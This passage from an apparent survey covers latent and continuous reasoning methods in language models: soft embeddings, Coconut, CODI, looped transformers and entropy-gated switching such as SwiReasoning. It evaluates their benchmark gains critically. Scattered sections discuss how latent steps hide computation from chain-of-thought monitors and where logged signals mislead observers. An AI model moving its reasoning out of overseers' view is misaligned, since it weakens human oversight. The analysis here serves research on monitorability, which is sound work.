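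Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite for plain Soft Thinking. For example, QwQ-32B's score rose from 83.8% to 86.3% on four mathematics and science tests. They reported the best-performing combination of Cold Stop settings, which favours their method. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score on that test by 3.3 points. The true gain from plain soft embeddings is probably small or negative.

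The method in the last column adds randomness. Wu and colleagues draw a random number g(i) from the Gumbel distribution for each token i and use weights proportional to exp((log p(i) + g(i)) / τ), with τ = 0.5. The blend then usually leans towards one token, chosen roughly as in ordinary sampling, but keeps some of the others. The gain over sampled tokens is at most about one point, so most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking comes from restoring randomness. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. An observer has to log the weights after the Gumbel noise is added, because those weights determine the next input.

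Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that soft embeddings often involve little blending of tokens. For QwQ-32B, the average entropy of the weights was 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 95–5 split between two tokens. Replacing a soft embedding with its top token left the hidden states almost unchanged (average cosine similarity 0.996). Where entropy was high, the weight was usually split between prepositions or punctuation marks rather than between ideas.

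Even a blend with equal weights tends to collapse. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) blended three words for things of different colours, such as blood, grass and sky, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and asked the model what colour the blend was. The model gave the first colour a probability of 99.5% on average. Backour also scored how well the final layer preserved two-word blends, from 0 (a hard switch to the word with more weight) to 1 (perfect preservation). Scores for trained Qwen3.5 models fell from 0.63 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.13 at 27 billion. Untrained copies of the same networks scored 0.82 and 0.61, so training causes much of the distortion, and larger models distort blends more.

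A second cause would remain even if the layers preserved the blend perfectly. Take two tokens, A and B, with weights w and 1 − w, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u = 0 is an even split and u = 1 is pure A. If neither token has an overall advantage, averaging the scores and applying softmax gives

u(next) = tanh(L × u / 2),

where L measures how strongly the two branches disagree about what comes next. Starting from a 60–40 blend with L = 4, the weight on A goes 0.60, 0.69, 0.82, 0.93, 0.97. With L = 1 it goes 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, and the model soon cannot tell a 60–40 blend from a 40–60 one. The switch between the two behaviours is at L = 2, and Backour measured values mostly above 2 in the two models tested, a Qwen and a Gemma.

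If the model mostly follows the top token, the printed trace leaves out little that matters, which is good for oversight but weakens the case for the method. However, Wu and colleagues found some steps at which the blend led to a different continuation than the top token alone would have, and over a long chain these steps moved the reasoning away from the greedy path.

### Hidden-state feedback

A soft embedding still passes through the vocabulary, but Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), skips the vocabulary. In latent mode, the model uses the top layer's hidden state at the last position directly as the next input vector. One marker opens latent mode and another closes it. To decide when to close it, Hao and colleagues tried a trained classifier and a fixed number of latent steps. Both worked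 about equally well, and they used the fixed number.

This design needs training because a model's output vectors don't normally resemble its input vectors. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on QwQ-32B without training, the model solved no problems on AIME 2024 or the coding test LiveCodeBench, and ran to the length limit every time.

Coconut's training starts with ordinary written solutions. At stage k, training replaces the first k written steps with k × c latent steps, where c is one or two, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. No loss applies to the latent steps, so they only have to encode whatever helps predict that text, not the sentences they replace.

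Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their method, Coconut, scored 34.1% with six latent steps, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for answering directly. Without the staged training, Coconut scored 14.4%. On ProsQA, a synthetic test that requires finding a path through statements such as "every dax is a wug", Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%.

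Hao and colleagues explained the ProsQA result as a search in which one vector holds several candidate paths. In one example, the model gave its most probable first move a probability of 0.33, then gave 0.87 to a descendant of a different first move. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the latent steps from four fine-tuned models. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point, and the final answer already dominated the predictions at the start of the latent steps. Hao and colleagues' own comparisons are consistent with this finding. A model trained on the same schedule without latent steps scored 95.5% on ProsQA but only 21.6% on GSM8K. The latent steps therefore seem to help with arithmetic but contribute little on the task meant to show parallel search. By contrast, a two-layer model trained from scratch scored 94.5% on a simplified ProsQA with its latent steps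 and 13.8% without them, and those steps encoded several options.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the staged schedule with self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. As teacher it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As student it takes six latent steps and then gives the answer. The training loss has three parts:

L = α × L(teacher) + β × L(student) + γ × L(KD).

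- L(teacher) is the average of −log P over the tokens of the written reasoning and the answer, given the question.
- L(student) is the average of −log P over the answer tokens only, given the question and the latent steps.
- L(KD), the distillation loss, is the average over layers of |h(teacher) − h(student)|, where h is the hidden state at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". Its gradient changes only the student's side.

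The third loss transfers the teacher's reasoning to the student. The teacher's hidden state at the colon draws on all the written steps, and the loss trains the student to reach a similar state without them. Shen and colleagues drop the last written step from the training data because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it. A small two-layer network transforms each hidden state before it re-enters the model.

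On GSM8K, CODI with GPT-2 scored 43.7%, against 44.1% for written reasoning. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 55.6% against 61.6%, a wider gap. CODI ran about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning in bare equations and 5.9 times as fast as written reasoning in full sentences.

CODI constrains where the latent steps end up but not what each one contains. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu et al., 2025) found that such loose supervision can fail. When Coconut used five latent steps instead of four, its accuracy fell to 12.5%. The latent vectors had become nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, with the arithmetic operators lost.

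SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second language model that receives one latent vector z(k) and has to write out the k-th reasoning step. Its loss is

L(step) = −Σ log P(token j of step k | z(k), earlier tokens of step k),

summed over all steps and tokens, and training minimises a weighted sum of this and the ordinary answer loss. The gradient flows through the decoder into the latent vectors, so each one has to contain enough information to reconstruct its own step. This raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%. CODI gained only 0.6 points with GPT-2 and 3.0 with an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

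The raw log of a hidden-state step is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2. Passing this vector through the model's output layer gives a list of likely tokens, which in arithmetic problems often include intermediate results. But the model never chooses a token from that list, and Coconut's training does nothing to keep the list meaningful. SIM-CoT gives a better readout through a decoder used in training, which developers can discard afterward to save computation or keep to translate each latent step into text. The translation shows what the decoder can recover from the vector, which isn't necessarily what the model goes on to use.

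### Looped transformers

The third design keeps every token and adds computation before each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with three groups of layers. The first two layers convert the input into vectors, the next four form a block that the model can repeat, and the last two produce the next-token distribution. The repeated block starts from a random state and receives the converted input again on every loop, which keeps the process stable. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers act like 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2).

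Each loop passes the hidden state at every position to the next. The model normally has to learn to do this in pretraining. Geiping and colleagues drew a random number of loops for each training step, averaging about 32, so that the model would work at many depths. The training needed no written demonstrations of reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each extra loop adds computation, because it is another full pass through the block, and memory use, because standard software stores separate attention data for each loop.

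A looped model needs an exit rule if it is to spend fewer loops on easy tokens. Ouro, a family of looped models described by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, repeats its entire stack up to four times and has a learned gate. After loop t, the gate computes an exit probability λ(t), defined like PonderNet's. The model stops at the first loop where the cumulative exit probability,

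1 − (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t)),

reaches a threshold q. With λ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the cumulative probabilities are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.79, and the fourth loop brings the total to 1. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, but a threshold of 0.9 makes it run all four, even though the average exit implied by the gate is 2.3 loops.

Such a gate is difficult to train because it also controls how much training signal each loop receives. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate shifts weight to them, and the extra training improves them further until every token uses the maximum number of loops. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its exit probabilities across loops. They then freeze the language model and train the gate to continue when the latest loop reduced the prediction loss. The target probability of continuing is σ(50 × (I − 0.005)),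 where I is the reduction, set to zero if the loss rose, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. A reduction of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, and no reduction gives 0.44, so the target probability of exiting at any one loop is never above 0.56.

In practice, Ouro's exits depend little on difficulty. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that most tokens exit at loop two or three, depending on the threshold, and usually at a similar depth to their neighbours. It attributes this to the reward for spreading exit probability across loops, which applies to each token separately and so discourages the gate from strongly favouring one exit for any token.

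An exit rule can also work without training. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) tests one that stops when the KL divergence (a measure of difference) between the next-token distributions of successive loops falls below a threshold. A trained probe did no better at either model size tested. Like CALM's hidden-state saturation, this rule detects when the prediction has settled, which doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct.

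A looped model still writes every token, so a monitor has a normal chain of thought to read, but more of the computation can happen between tokens. An observer can log the next-token distribution, the exit probability and the attention pattern after each loop. In Ouro, the per-loop distributions are meaningful because training applied a prediction loss at every loop. They show when the model's next-token prediction changed, but not why. They can also mislead. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that adding strong noise to Ouro's hidden states made the models more certain at every loop than they were without noise, while the average exit probability hardly moved.

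The designs can be combined. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) presents LOTUS, a looped model that produces several latent blocks in parallel and, much as SIM-CoT does, trains each to match a written step.

### What written and latent reasoning can each compute

Xu and Sato (2025) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (ICML 2026) that chain of thought and latent thought can each do things efficiently that the other can't. They treat a problem as a network of small operations, each using the results of earlier ones. A chain of thought works through the operations one at a time, so its number of steps grows with the size of the network. Coconut and looped transformers can do all the operations in a layer at once, so their number of iterations grows only with the network's depth. For example, combining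 1,024 inputs in pairs until one result remains takes 1,023 operations but only 10 layers.

Formally, for inputs of length n, latent reasoning with about (log n)^k iterations solves exactly the problems in TC^k, the class that polynomial-size circuits of about that depth can solve. A chain of thought with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). If TC^(k−1) is strictly smaller than TC^k, which is a standard conjecture, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful at equal step counts.

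Several other assumptions favour latent reasoning. The proof allows a different model for each input length, and the latent model's size grows with the number of operations, whereas the written-reasoning model can stay much smaller. Counting a loop as equal to a written step also favours latent reasoning, since a loop recomputes the whole sequence. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take comparable time because loops make better use of parallel hardware.

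Written reasoning has an advantage over latent reasoning when randomness helps, because a model that samples its tokens can run a randomised algorithm. For example, it can test random cases to estimate how many solutions a logical formula has. Xu and Sato show that, for some counting problems, a chain of thought of polynomial length can get within any chosen margin of the true number with high probability, while latent reasoning of polynomial length cannot. The result assumes that randomised approximation is strictly more powerful than deterministic approximation for such problems. It also assumes deterministic latent steps, so it may not apply to soft embeddings with Gumbel noise.

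Small trained models behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The table shows the smallest number of loops or written steps tested at which each model reached its best accuracy.

| Task | Looped transformer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 group elements | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 steps |
| Graph connectivity | 99.0% with 6 loops | 100% with 64 steps |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7% with 8 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
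| Edit distance between strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

When the task was to sample valid colourings of a graph uniformly, written reasoning came closer to uniform than the looped model, which concentrated on fewer colourings.

The first theorem is more worrying for monitoring, since a handful of latent iterations could replace hundreds of written steps on a problem that splits into parallel parts. But the theorems compare purely written reasoning with purely latent reasoning. Xu and Sato deliberately left out Coconut's ability to switch between the two, and a gated model relies on that switching.

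## Gates that stop writing when the model is unsure

Some gates have the model write tokens while it is confident and take latent steps when it is unsure. The rationale is that a soft embedding should keep the alternatives open until later steps favour one. *ThinkRouter* (2026) uses the opposite rule, on the grounds that blending low-confidence alternatives adds noise.

SwiReasoning is the main example of a gate that switches to latent reasoning when the model is unsure. SeLaR and DyLaR change the threshold and the latent vector, and Latent Entropy-Aware Decoding adapts the method to images. All four work on existing models without further training.

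### How SwiReasoning switches

Shi, Asi and colleagues (2025), in *SwiReasoning*, divide a chain of thought into blocks that are either explicit or latent. At each step t the gate compares the entropy H(t) with a reference entropy, which is the entropy at the most recent switch. Two conditions govern the switching:

- The model leaves explicit mode if H(t) is above the reference and it has spent at least W(E→L) steps in the block.
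- The model leaves latent mode if H(t) is below the reference and it has spent at least W(L→E) steps in the block.

The new mode starts at the next step. The entropy that triggered the switch becomes the new reference, and the step count resets to zero. Because the reference changes with each switch, an entropy of 0.8 nats counts as rising confidence after a switch at 1.1 and as falling confidence after a switch at 0.5.

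The model must wait 512 steps before leaving explicit mode, but it can leave latent mode without waiting. Shi and colleagues argue that written reasoning needs time to develop a line of argument, and that a brief spike in entropy shouldn't interrupt it. Once confidence has recovered, though, latent steps only add noise.

In this small example, the wait is 2 steps instead of 512. The model starts in explicit mode at step 0 with a reference entropy of 0.5.

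| Step | Mode | Entropy | Reference | Steps waited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | Above the reference, but too early to switch |
| 2 | Explicit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | Below the reference, so no switch |
| 3 | Explicit | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3 | Latent from step 4, new reference 1.1 |
| 4 | Latent | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0 | Still above the reference, so no switch |
| 5 | Latent | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 | Explicit from step 6, new reference 0.8 |
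| 6 | Explicit | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | Below the reference, so no switch |

The model runs in latent mode at steps 4 and 5 and writes no token. Entropy has already fallen at step 5, but the rule changes only the mode of the next step, so the model still passes on a blend. For the same reason, the model writes a token at step 3 despite an entropy of 1.1.

The pseudocode for SwiReasoning differs slightly from this rule. It applies the new mode at the step that triggers the switch, and the first step of each explicit block still passes on a blended vector. With the same entropies, none of steps 3, 4 and 5 would commit to a token. The pseudocode also starts every chain in latent mode.

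At each switch the gate mixes in the vector of a marker that the model knows from training. The first latent step of a block receives some of the marker that opens the thinking phase:

e ← α × e + (1 − α) × e(start of thinking).

The input to the first step of an explicit block includes some of the closing marker, mixed in using a weight β instead of α. Both weights rise towards 1 as the chain gets longer, so the markers make up less of the input. Shi and colleagues start β at 0.7, which makes the closing marker 30% of the input at an early switch.

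When β started at 0, 0.1 or 0.2, the smallest model averaged 39% to 41% on five tests, because the marker made it stop thinking too soon. When β started at 0.3, the model averaged 60.7%. A jump this abrupt is expected if the model treats a blend as either one token or the other. Mixing in the opening marker had less effect. The best single starting value for α was 1.0, which leaves that marker out.

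A cap on the number of switches limits overthinking. Once the number of returns from latent to explicit mode reaches half the cap, the program inserts the marker that ends the thinking phase at each further return. If the count exceeds the cap, the program inserts "The final answer is" and limits how many more tokens the model can write.

### Accuracy and token savings

Shi and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their 11 benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding and general question answering. With ample token limits, the method raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 3.1 percentage points over ordinary sampled chains of thought, depending on the model and subject. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on the mathematics and science tests, with the gain also given as a number of questions.

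| Test | Written reasoning | Soft Thinking | SwiReasoning | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 6 of 1,319 |
| MATH-500 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 12 of 500 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 3 of 198 |
| AIME 2024 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 79.2 | 1 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 0.75 of 30 |

The fractions arise because Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs on each AIME contest. The largest AIME gain was 5 points, or 1.5 questions out of 30. Over eight runs, that is 12 more correct answers out of 240. If every answer had a 50% chance of being correct, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The actual standard error is probably nearer 3 points, because a model answers many questions correctly almost every time or almost never. A single gain of 5 points is therefore weak evidence, but all four models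 improved on both contests, which is more persuasive.

Shi and colleagues chose the starting value of α separately for each benchmark. For Qwen3-1.7B, each reported score is the best from a sweep of 11 values on the same test questions. These scores average 62.9%, compared with 60.2% for written reasoning. The best single value for all five benchmarks gives an average of 61.9%, and the mean over all 11 values is 60.7%. Most of the reported 2.7-point gain on this model therefore depends on choosing the starting value after seeing the results.

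Token efficiency here means accuracy per generated token, relative to the same ratio for written reasoning at its most accurate. Under tight budgets, SwiReasoning raised it by 57% to 79% on average. The ICLR 2026 listing of *SwiReasoning* gives a range of 56% to 79%, with accuracy gains of 1.5 to 2.8 points on mathematics and science.

Much of the efficiency gain comes from getting the model to answer before it runs out of tokens. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B scored 0% when its written reasoning was cut off at 1,024 tokens. That is far below chance, so the model must have run out of tokens before it answered. With SwiReasoning, the same model scored 39.4% using 867 tokens.

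Shi and colleagues ran a useful control in which they kept the forced endings but turned latent mode off. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B scored as follows:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, cut off | 25.6 | 1,022 |
| Forced ending, no latent steps | 68.6 | 1,207 |
| Full SwiReasoning | 72.4 | 1,189 |

Most of the improvement comes from the forced ending, which is a form of early exit. The latent steps added 3.8 points here and 3.2 on average over five tests. Without a tight budget, SwiReasoning does not shorten the chain of thought. Qwen3-8B's chains were 3% to 8% longer than ordinary ones when it reached the accuracies in the earlier table.

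### A gate that works almost like a timer

Shi and colleagues found more switches on harder tests, with medians of 44 to 69 on the AIME contests, and concluded that the method adapts to difficulty. But harder questions also produce longer chains, and a gate that can switch every 512 steps will switch more times in a longer chain.

The most extreme chain had 151 switches. A chain that starts in latent mode and switches that many times completes 75 explicit blocks, which take up at least 38,400 steps because each must last through a 512-step waiting window. Chains on these contests could run to 38,912 tokens, leaving at most 512 steps, or 1.3% of the chain, for latent reasoning. The gate must also have returned to latent mode within about seven steps, on average, of the end of each waiting window.

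In that chain, the timing depended much more on the waiting window than on the model's confidence. The rule makes this likely in other chains too, because the reference for an explicit block is the entropy at which confidence recovered, which is often low. Once 512 steps have passed, the next slightly uncertain token is enough to trigger a switch.

The result also depends on the length of the window. With written reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 91.2% on GSM8K and MATH-500. SwiReasoning averaged 91.9% with a window of 512, but with windows of 64, 128, 256 and 1,024 it averaged between 90.3% and 91.2%, no better than written reasoning. With no window, it averaged 89.1%. Averaged over all five tests, however, SwiReasoning beat written reasoning by 0.8 to 2.7 points with every window from 64 to 1,024.

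### SeLaR: a fixed threshold and a push away from the top token

Fu and Luo (2026) argue in *SeLaR* that a gate based on changes in entropy fires too easily and therefore needs waiting windows to steady it. SeLaR instead decides each step separately. It takes the three most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and divides their entropy by log 3 to get a number h between 0 and 1. If h exceeds a threshold, the model receives a soft embedding of the three tokens. Otherwise, it receives one sampled token.

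A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 76–24 between two tokens. Fu and Luo show that most steps are far more certain than that, with h below 0.2 at 74% to 83% of Qwen3-8B's steps, depending on the benchmark. With the thresholds they chose, about one step in ten was latent.

Plain soft embeddings tend to behave like their top token, so SeLaR pushes the blend away from it:

e(new) = e + h × (e − e(top)).

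If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then h is 0.82 and the weights become 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18, so the runner-up now has the most weight. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the weights become −0.19, 0.69 and 0.50, so the new vector subtracts part of the most probable token. The push therefore not only preserves the alternatives but favours them over the model's first choice.

SeLaR raised Qwen3-8B's average on five tests from 79.7% to 83.6%. The average rose by 0.8 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2.5 for the 32-billion one and 2.8 for the distilled Llama model. On Qwen3-8B, all of the average gain came from the two AIME contests, where SeLaR got two more questions right in 2024 and four more in 2025. It gained 0.4 points on GSM8K, lost 1.0 on MATH-500 and tied on GPQA Diamond. The AIME scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 30, as expected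 from a single run.

Fu and Luo also picked the threshold that gave the best score on each benchmark. With a threshold of 0.5 on every benchmark, the average was 80.9%, a gain of 1.2 points. As the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the AIME 2025 scores were 80%, 70%, 80%, 70% and 57%. These changes are larger than most of the effects the comparison is supposed to detect.

Their rerun of SwiReasoning is the closest thing to an independent replication. SwiReasoning scored below written reasoning on Qwen3-1.7B (57.9% against 61.0%) and Qwen3-8B (76.4% against 79.7%), but above it on the Llama model (59.3% against 57.8%). On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B got 60.0% in the rerun, compared with 79.2% in Shi and colleagues' eight-run average. The gap of nearly six questions is large even for a single run, and it's unclear whether chance or a difference in set-up explains it.

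SeLaR's pseudocode samples a token for the readable output at every step, including latent ones. At latent steps, the transcript shows a token that the model never received as input.

### DyLaR: a richer vector

A soft embedding can only be an average of token vectors, but a hidden state may hold information that no such average can express. DyLaR, which Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, introduced, tries to recover some of that information:

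1. Compute the ordinary soft embedding, c(0), from the hidden state h.
2. Subtract it to get a residual, r(1) = h − c(0).
3. Pass the residual through the model's output layer as though it were a hidden state, and form another soft embedding, c(1), from the resulting probabilities.
4. Repeat with r(2) = r(1) − c(1) to get c(2).
5. Feed back c(0) + w(1)c(1) + w(2)c(2).

The weights are w(k) = 3e^(−k) / (1 + exp(−2‖c(k)‖)), where ‖c(k)‖ is the length of the vector c(k). So w(1) is between 0.55 and 1.10, and w(2) is between 0.20 and 0.41. The weights on the token vectors now sum to more than 1, so the result can lie outside the range of ordinary averages.

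The case for this method is mainly its results, since it isn't obvious why it should work. Models don't normally produce hidden states that resemble input vectors, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning, and the output layer was never trained to read the remainder.

DyLaR takes a latent step whenever entropy over the full vocabulary is at least 0.1 nats. A 98–2 split between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.098 nats, so the model has to be nearly certain before it writes a token. DyLaR uses no waiting window or moving reference.

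Lv and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-following models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which produce much shorter chains than the reasoning models above. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points for Llama and 5.0 for Qwen on four knowledge tests, and by 2.1 and 1.7 points on four science and mathematics tests. Chains were 9% to 18% shorter, but inference took about 5% longer than with written reasoning.

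Lv and colleagues say the gains are larger on knowledge tests because latent steps suit retrieval and abstraction. Length limits may be another reason. Qwen's largest gain was on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 18.0%, but its written chains on that test averaged exactly 512 tokens, which suggests that nearly all of them hit a limit. On CommonsenseQA, where the written chains averaged 306 tokens, the gain was only 1.7 points. A method that shortens reasoning lets the model finish more answers before the cut-off, whether or not the reasoning improves.

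The ablations on Qwen separate the vector from the gate.

| Version | MATH-500 (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 68.0 | 28.4 |
| Gate with raw hidden states | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gate with plain soft embeddings | 68.3 | 29.6 |
| Fixed latent steps | 68.8 | 31.6 |
| Latent at every step | 69.2 | 32.1 |
| Full DyLaR | 70.4 | 36.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the richer vector. The gate barely improves on written reasoning when it uses a plain soft embedding, but with the richer vector, even a model that never writes during its reasoning does better than one that always writes. Adding the gate then raises scores by another 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

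### Latent Entropy-Aware Decoding: adding a reminder of the image

In *Thinking in Uncertainty*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply SwiReasoning's rule to models that reason about images. They noticed that hallucinations, such as descriptions of things that aren't in the picture, often follow words like "because", "however" and "wait", where the model's entropy tends to be high. Masking high-entropy tokens reduced performance much more than masking low-entropy ones, especially early in the chain.

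Their method, Latent Entropy-Aware Decoding (LEAD), uses the same moving reference and asymmetric waiting as SwiReasoning. A window of 128 steps worked best, and the default cap is five switches. LEAD also adds a *visual anchor* to the first latent step of each block:

e ← 0.6 × e + 0.4 × e(visual).

Here e(visual) is the average of the vectors for three special tokens that mark where an image begins, where its content goes and where it ends. These vectors are the same for every image, so the anchor contains no information about what a particular image shows, though it may prompt the model to attend to the image again.

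Xu and colleagues tested five 7-billion-parameter models, and all five improved. For R1-Onevision-7B, average accuracy rose by 3.6 points on general image tests, 2.0 on mathematics and 3.2 on science. Its score on MMHalu, a hallucination benchmark that runs from 0 to 6, rose from 3.52 to 3.80.

Running LEAD with an anchor strength of zero shows what the switching achieves without the anchor. VStar and MMEval-Pro are accuracy tests.

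| Model and test | Written reasoning | Gate without anchor | Gate with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, VStar | 66.5 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| R1-Onevision, MMEval-Pro | 69.4 | 71.9 | 73.9 |
| R1-Onevision, MMHalu | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.80 |
| Vision-R1, VStar | 78.5 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| Vision-R1, MMEval-Pro | 72.2 | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| Vision-R1, MMHalu | 3.64 | 3.69 | 3.89 |

In five of the six rows, the anchor contributes most of the gain. Mixing the same anchor into written steps would test whether it helps without latent steps.

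Entropy may also be a poor signal for images. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) points out that entropy can't distinguish difficulty in seeing an image from difficulty in reasoning about it. In its experiments, an entropy gate cut the average chain from 1,961 steps to 864 but gave limited gains in accuracy. A gate based on the model's attention to the image relative to the text separated the two kinds of difficulty better.

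### Does the blend keep several continuations open?

Earlier experiments on soft embeddings mostly suggest that it does not. Wu and colleagues found that the top token usually takes over within a few layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared entropy layer by layer in QwQ-32B and found nearly identical profiles for Soft Thinking and written reasoning, with entropy falling almost to zero by the final layer in both. They suggest that training on next-token prediction makes models commit to one token in their last layers, since small models trained from scratch on latent reasoning showed a much weaker drop.

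Those entropy profiles average over all steps. At most steps the model is confident, so the blend contains little besides the top token. A gate selects the uncertain steps, where other tokens make up more of the blend. Shi and colleagues found higher entropy in latent mode than in explicit mode (0.444 against 0.213 nats), and the candidate tokens were less similar. But the gate enters latent mode because entropy is high, so some of that difference would appear even if latent steps had no effect.

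Fu and Luo took 200 uncertain steps, at which the top token was less than twice as probable as the runner-up, and ran the model separately on the top token, the runner-up, the plain blend and SeLaR's adjusted blend. At each layer, they measured how much the ten most likely tokens for each blend overlapped with those for each single token. The plain blend's overlap with the top token's run rose from about 0.45 to 0.73 in the deeper layers, while its overlap with the runner-up's run stayed near 0.40. In the deep layers, the adjusted blend's overlap was about 0.55 with the top token's run and 0.60 with the runner-up's.

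So the plain blend leans towards its top token even where the model is unsure, and SeLaR's push largely removes that bias. It is less clear that two lines of reasoning survive, because the two single-token runs probably share some of their likely tokens, which would count towards both overlaps. The experiment also covers only one step after the blend, whereas the rationale requires the alternatives to last until the model can use later evidence to choose between them.

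Keeping alternatives open could also do harm. Shi and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which a gecko may walk only on the walls and ceiling of a room. SwiReasoning gave a path length of 4√13 instead of the correct 2√113, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the latent steps blurred the constraint. But the written solution includes the correct constraint, and the mistake appears later, in an explicit calculation. Without a rerun with latent mode off, there's no good reason to blame the latent steps.

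### Does it matter when the latent steps happen?

The usual test compares the gate with constant settings. Average accuracy (%) on the same five tests with Qwen3-8B was as follows:

| Method | Always written | Always latent | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiReasoning | 78.9 | 77.5 | 80.9 |
| SeLaR | 79.7 | 78.4 | 83.6 |
| SeLaR without the push | 79.7 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

The "always latent" figures for SwiReasoning and for SeLaR without the push come from Soft Thinking, which uses slightly different settings. In LEAD's tests, the moving threshold also did better than staying in either mode throughout.

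The result in the last row conflicts with the shared rationale. That variant uses plain soft embeddings only at uncertain steps, as the rationale recommends, but scores 4 points below written reasoning. DyLaR's version with plain soft embeddings gained only 0.3 points on MATH-500 and 1.3 on TriviaQA. In both methods, choosing uncertain steps helps much only when the vector is also changed.

Beating an always-latent model is also an easy test when constant latent reasoning does worse than writing, because any rule that takes fewer latent steps will tend to bring the score back towards that of written reasoning. Sampling is another possible explanation for the gain. Wu and colleagues found that restoring randomness accounts for most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their explicit blocks also restore randomness.

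Fixed schedules are a closer comparison, and DyLaR's gate beat its fixed latent steps by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 4.5 on TriviaQA. *LaTER* (2026), which runs a latent phase first and then writes out the rest of the reasoning, also found a fixed number of latent steps brittle. It instead ends the latent phase when entropy crosses a threshold or when the most likely token is one that would end the text. These results favour adapting to the model's state over using a fixed schedule, but the two approaches can differ in the number of latent steps as well as their placement.

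A random gate would test whether the confidence signal is needed. It would take as many latent steps as the real gate, in blocks of the same length, but at random points in the chain. None of the main ablations for the four methods includes one. The comparison would be especially informative for SwiReasoning, because its longest chain closely followed the waiting window. If random timing worked as well, the confidence signal would be unnecessary, and the benefit would have to come from the occasional disturbance, the markers or the forced endings.

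*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) identifies two limits of SwiReasoning that better timing alone wouldn't remove. The model isn't trained to take latent steps, and an outside entropy rule determines where they occur. The paper therefore trains the model to produce a special switching token and to carry out the latent steps that follow.

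## Gates that stop writing when the model is confident, and gates learned in training

Some gates do the opposite, having the model take latent steps while it is confident and write when it is unsure. The argument is that predictable text adds little to a chain of thought, whereas an uncertain step needs a definite token for later steps to build on. ThinkRouter applies this rule to existing models, and Selective Latent Thinking trains a model to follow it. Both papers also test a gate that takes latent steps at random.

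### ThinkRouter: latent when one token leads

At each step of the thinking phase, ThinkRouter compares the highest next-token probability with a threshold. If the probability is below the threshold, the model writes one sampled token. Otherwise it takes a latent step and receives a soft embedding, which is a weighted blend of up to ten tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 lead to a latent step, while 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 lead to a written token. At that threshold, the leading token has at least 90% of the weight in every blend, so these latent steps are much closer to ordinary tokens than SwiReasoning's are.

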